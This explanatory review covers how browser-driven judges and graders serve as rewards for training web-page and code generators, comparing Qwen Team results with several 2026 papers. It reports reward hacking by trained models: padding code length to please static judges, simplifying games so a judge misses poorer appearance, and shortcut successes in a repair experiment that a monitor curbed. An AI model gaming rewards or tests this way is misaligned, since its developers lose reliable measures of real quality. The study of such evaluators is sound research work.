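1. A program opens the page and collects its accessibility tree, the browser's state and the keys to which the page responds. The system also prepares two lists of criteria, one critical and one for details.
2. A planning model writes the complete list of actions at once. It chooses from a fixed set that includes clicking, scrolling, filling in forms, hovering and pressing keys.
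3. A Playwright server performs the actions in a real browser. It records the screen and saves a screenshot, changes to the DOM and console messages after each action.
4. A judge model examines frames from the recording, together with the source code, and scores the page against the criteria.

The Qwen Team decided against a fully autonomous tester, which chooses its actions one at a time, because of the resources it needs and because one mistake can lead to others. *InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) later measured both problems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as an autonomous tester while training a page generator. Testing took 214 seconds per page and 39.9% of the training time, more than either building the pages or updating the weights. The tester's success rate was 65.8% on tasks that averaged 16 steps. A tester that got 97.4% of individual steps right would have about the same success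 rate if every step had to succeed and errors were independent.

However, a plan written in advance may miss working features. When the Qwen Team gave the planner the checklist, the ratings of both generators it tested rose by about 15 points on the benchmark described below, probably because the new actions reached more of the features the checklist covered.

### What training with the interactive judge achieved

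The team ran reinforcement learning with three judges: a screenshot-based judge, a hybrid static judge and the interactive judge. With the static judges, the generator learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and program code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the generator scored higher on test tasks. The team presents these results as curves, without final figures.

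The team also used the interactive judge for rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected attempts. The judge chose the best of four attempts at each task, and the team trained an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the chosen pages. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a test with human raters and from 1509 to 1545 on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark that uses Elo ratings based on comparisons between models. The 36-point gain means the new version would be expected to win about 55% of comparisons with the old one.

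Both benchmarks are internal to the Qwen Team. QwenWebBench also appears to use the interactive judge for its scores, so part of that gain may reflect pages that suit this judge. The ratings are also noisy, differing by up to 26 points when the same recordings were judged five times. The human test is better evidence, but the team does not report how many tasks or raters it involved.

The team used the judge in training Qwen3.7-Max, which ranked fourth on the public Code Arena leaderboard at release, behind only Claude models. That training had many other components, so the judge's contribution to the ranking is unclear.

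### Independent experiments on the choice of reward

*WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a better evaluator trains a better generator. Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model several times on the same requests, changing only the reward. One reward came from a model operating the browser. Another came from a grader that works out the required tests from the user's request, writes them as Playwright scripts for the particular page, and has a model judge the recorded evidence.

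The researchers improved this grader before training began. They planted 778 faults in copies of 100 working applications, traced the grader's wrong verdicts to the stage that had caused them, and kept a correction only if it helped on separate applications. They then tested the graders on 160 faults and 20 working pages that had played no part in the tuning. The rewards in this table also included a score for appearance:

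| Source of the functional reward | Planted faults caught | Working pages accepted | Generator's score on WebGen-Bench | Generator's score on fixed browser tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 33.6% | 25.6% |
| Model operating the browser | 60% | 80% | 42.7% | 29.3% |
| Scripts, before improvement | 65% | 80% | 44.1% | 33.5% |
| Scripts, after improvement | 85% | 95% | 52.0% | 39.9% |

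WebGen-Bench has 647 tests for 101 requested websites. The fixed browser tests come from a separate benchmark, so the generator learned more than how to satisfy the grader that trained it. The two versions of the scripts differed only in how accurately they judged pages, so comparing them shows the effect of that accuracy. The untuned grader still raised both scores, which suggests that a training signal can be useful even if it misses a third of the faults.

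Xiao and colleagues also replaced their autonomous tester with scripts, which cut the time needed to calculate rewards by more than 97%. Their generator had to rebuild a page from pictures of it before and after each action, so the correct actions and results were known in advance. Training the generator only to imitate good examples improved the pages' appearance but lowered the share of actions that worked from 20.6% to 15.8% on one benchmark. Adding reinforcement learning with the scripts raised that share to 46.4%. This method is less suited to requests for new applications, where nobody has recorded the correct behavior.

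An autonomous tester can still work as a reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, used one that took up to eight turns per page. A judge assessed each action while the tester continued, which saved time, and then gave the whole page a score. They trained a Qwen3.6 model on 640 requests, mostly for games, and added parts to the reward one at a time:

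| Reward | WebGen-Bench | Appearance of games | Functioning of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Browser tester | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| Plus a penalty for looking worse than a reference page | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| Plus extra credit for code that ran during successful actions | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

With the browser tester alone, the games worked better but looked much worse. The generator had learned to simplify them, and the judge overlooked this when the controls worked. The Qwen Team's interactive judge avoided rewarding longer code, but this experiment shows that an interactive judge can have a different weakness. Comparing each page with one built by GPT-5.5 largely corrected this weakness. The last change identified which lines of code had run when an action succeeded, so the training algorithm could reinforce those lines more strongly.

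The earlier *WebGen-Agent*, by Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025), also found that appearance and function need separate attention. Training with rewards from screenshots alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WebGen-Bench accuracy from 38.9% to 40.2%, rewards from browser testing alone raised it to 40.4%, and both together raised it to 45.4%. The same vision model tested the websites during training and on the benchmark, so some of this gain could reflect that model's blind spots. The trained model also wrote more code. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign of richer websites, but the Qwen Team's experience with static judges suggests that longer code is not necessarily better.

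These gains may not transfer to other web tasks. When Xiao and colleagues trained a newer model with the *WebGen-Agent* method, it scored lower at rebuilding pages from pictures than the same model without that training.

### Training compared with revision

Wang and colleagues also used their evaluator's reports to revise finished games, both with the original generator and with the trained one:

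| Rounds of revision | Original generator: total | Original generator: functioning | Trained generator: total | Trained generator: functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.8 | 56.1 | 75.3 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 71.5 | 57.9 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 61.8 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 62.1 | 76.9 | 62.7 |

The trained generator's first draft was about as good as the original generator's work after two revisions. A developer pays for training once but pays for revision on every page, so training can be cheaper for a company that generates many pages. Someone who wants a single booking page would do better to revise it than to train a generator.

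Revision improved the trained generator's games slightly overall by making them look better, but it did not make them work any better. Training may already have removed most of the faults that this evaluator could find and the generator could fix. A developer should therefore test the finished pages with another evaluator, or at least with criteria that the training did not use.

### An evaluator for whole codebases

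For projects too large to check with a short list of clicks, the Qwen Team built an agent that inspects the entire codebase. It breaks the specification into a checklist, examines and tests the program, and reports the share of items that pass and an overall score. To test the agent, the team compared its scores with results from the original projects' test suites, across 104 projects with up to four generated versions each.

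Early versions of this evaluator often read the code without running it, so the team first told it to run tests. Later instructions told it to check the whole program, read only the parts of the code it needed, and not repair the code. These later changes raised the share of projects for which it chose the best version from 57.9% to 67.4%. A still longer list of rules lowered the share to 59.6%, probably because the model could not follow so many instructions at once.

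The right evaluator depends on the training method. An evaluator that chooses examples to imitate mainly needs to pass few bad examples. One used for reinforcement learning also has to rank attempts correctly and give them different scores. In the team's comparison, Qwen 3.7 Plus chose the best version more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 67.3% to 54.5%. But the versions that DeepSeek scored 8 or higher did slightly better on the original tests, averaging 0.611 against 0.595.

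The team then used evaluator scores to choose training examples for Qwen 3.6 Turbo. A stronger model had written all the examples:

| Training examples | Number | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Evaluator's score of 8 or higher | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All examples | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Most of the improvement came from simply training on the stronger model's work, and choosing the examples with the evaluator added another 1.91 points. This is a modest gain, since the score of the model trained on all examples fell by slightly more (1.99 points) between two checkpoints before rising again. Using every example gave the best result but required more training.

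The random selection is a useful control, but the team reports no similar control for the experiment with the best of four web pages. Additional training alone could therefore explain some of the rise from 78 to 84. It may explain only a little if the model produced the attempts itself, because a model usually learns less from imitating its own unselected work than from imitating a stronger model's.

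### Evaluators that change with the generator

The Qwen Team concludes that an evaluator has to improve along with the generator. An evaluator tuned on weak pages may be unable to tell good ones apart. In the team's software repair experiment, monitoring during training cut successes obtained by shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%. The team updated the monitor as new shortcuts appeared, but regularly rebuilding the interactive judge and the codebase evaluator is still a proposal.

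Experiments outside web design give the proposal some support. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trained a generator and a verifier together. When the researchers froze the verifier, its error rate rose as the generator improved, and results fell on all five benchmarks. *EvolveCoder* (2026) repeatedly made programming tests harder in response to the programs being tested, and reported steadier training and better results. *Code-A1* (2026) trained one model to write code and another to write tests that expose its bugs. The resulting coding model was at least as good as one trained on fixed, trusted tests.

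Training both the generator and the evaluator does not always help. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), one model learned to write programs and evaluate them using the same weights. It improved on the training problems but not on new ones. The paper links this failure to the shared weights, which is a reason to use separate models when training both.

Chen and colleagues took a more cautious approach by improving their grader first and then freezing it for the whole training run. With a frozen grader, a score of 80 means the same thing at the start and end of training, so a rising score cannot result from a more lenient grader. Their run lasted only 100 updates, and a longer one might have exposed more weaknesses. A developer can combine the two approaches by freezing the evaluator during each run, then having people check its verdicts on the new generator's pages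 and correcting the evaluator's mistakes before the next run.
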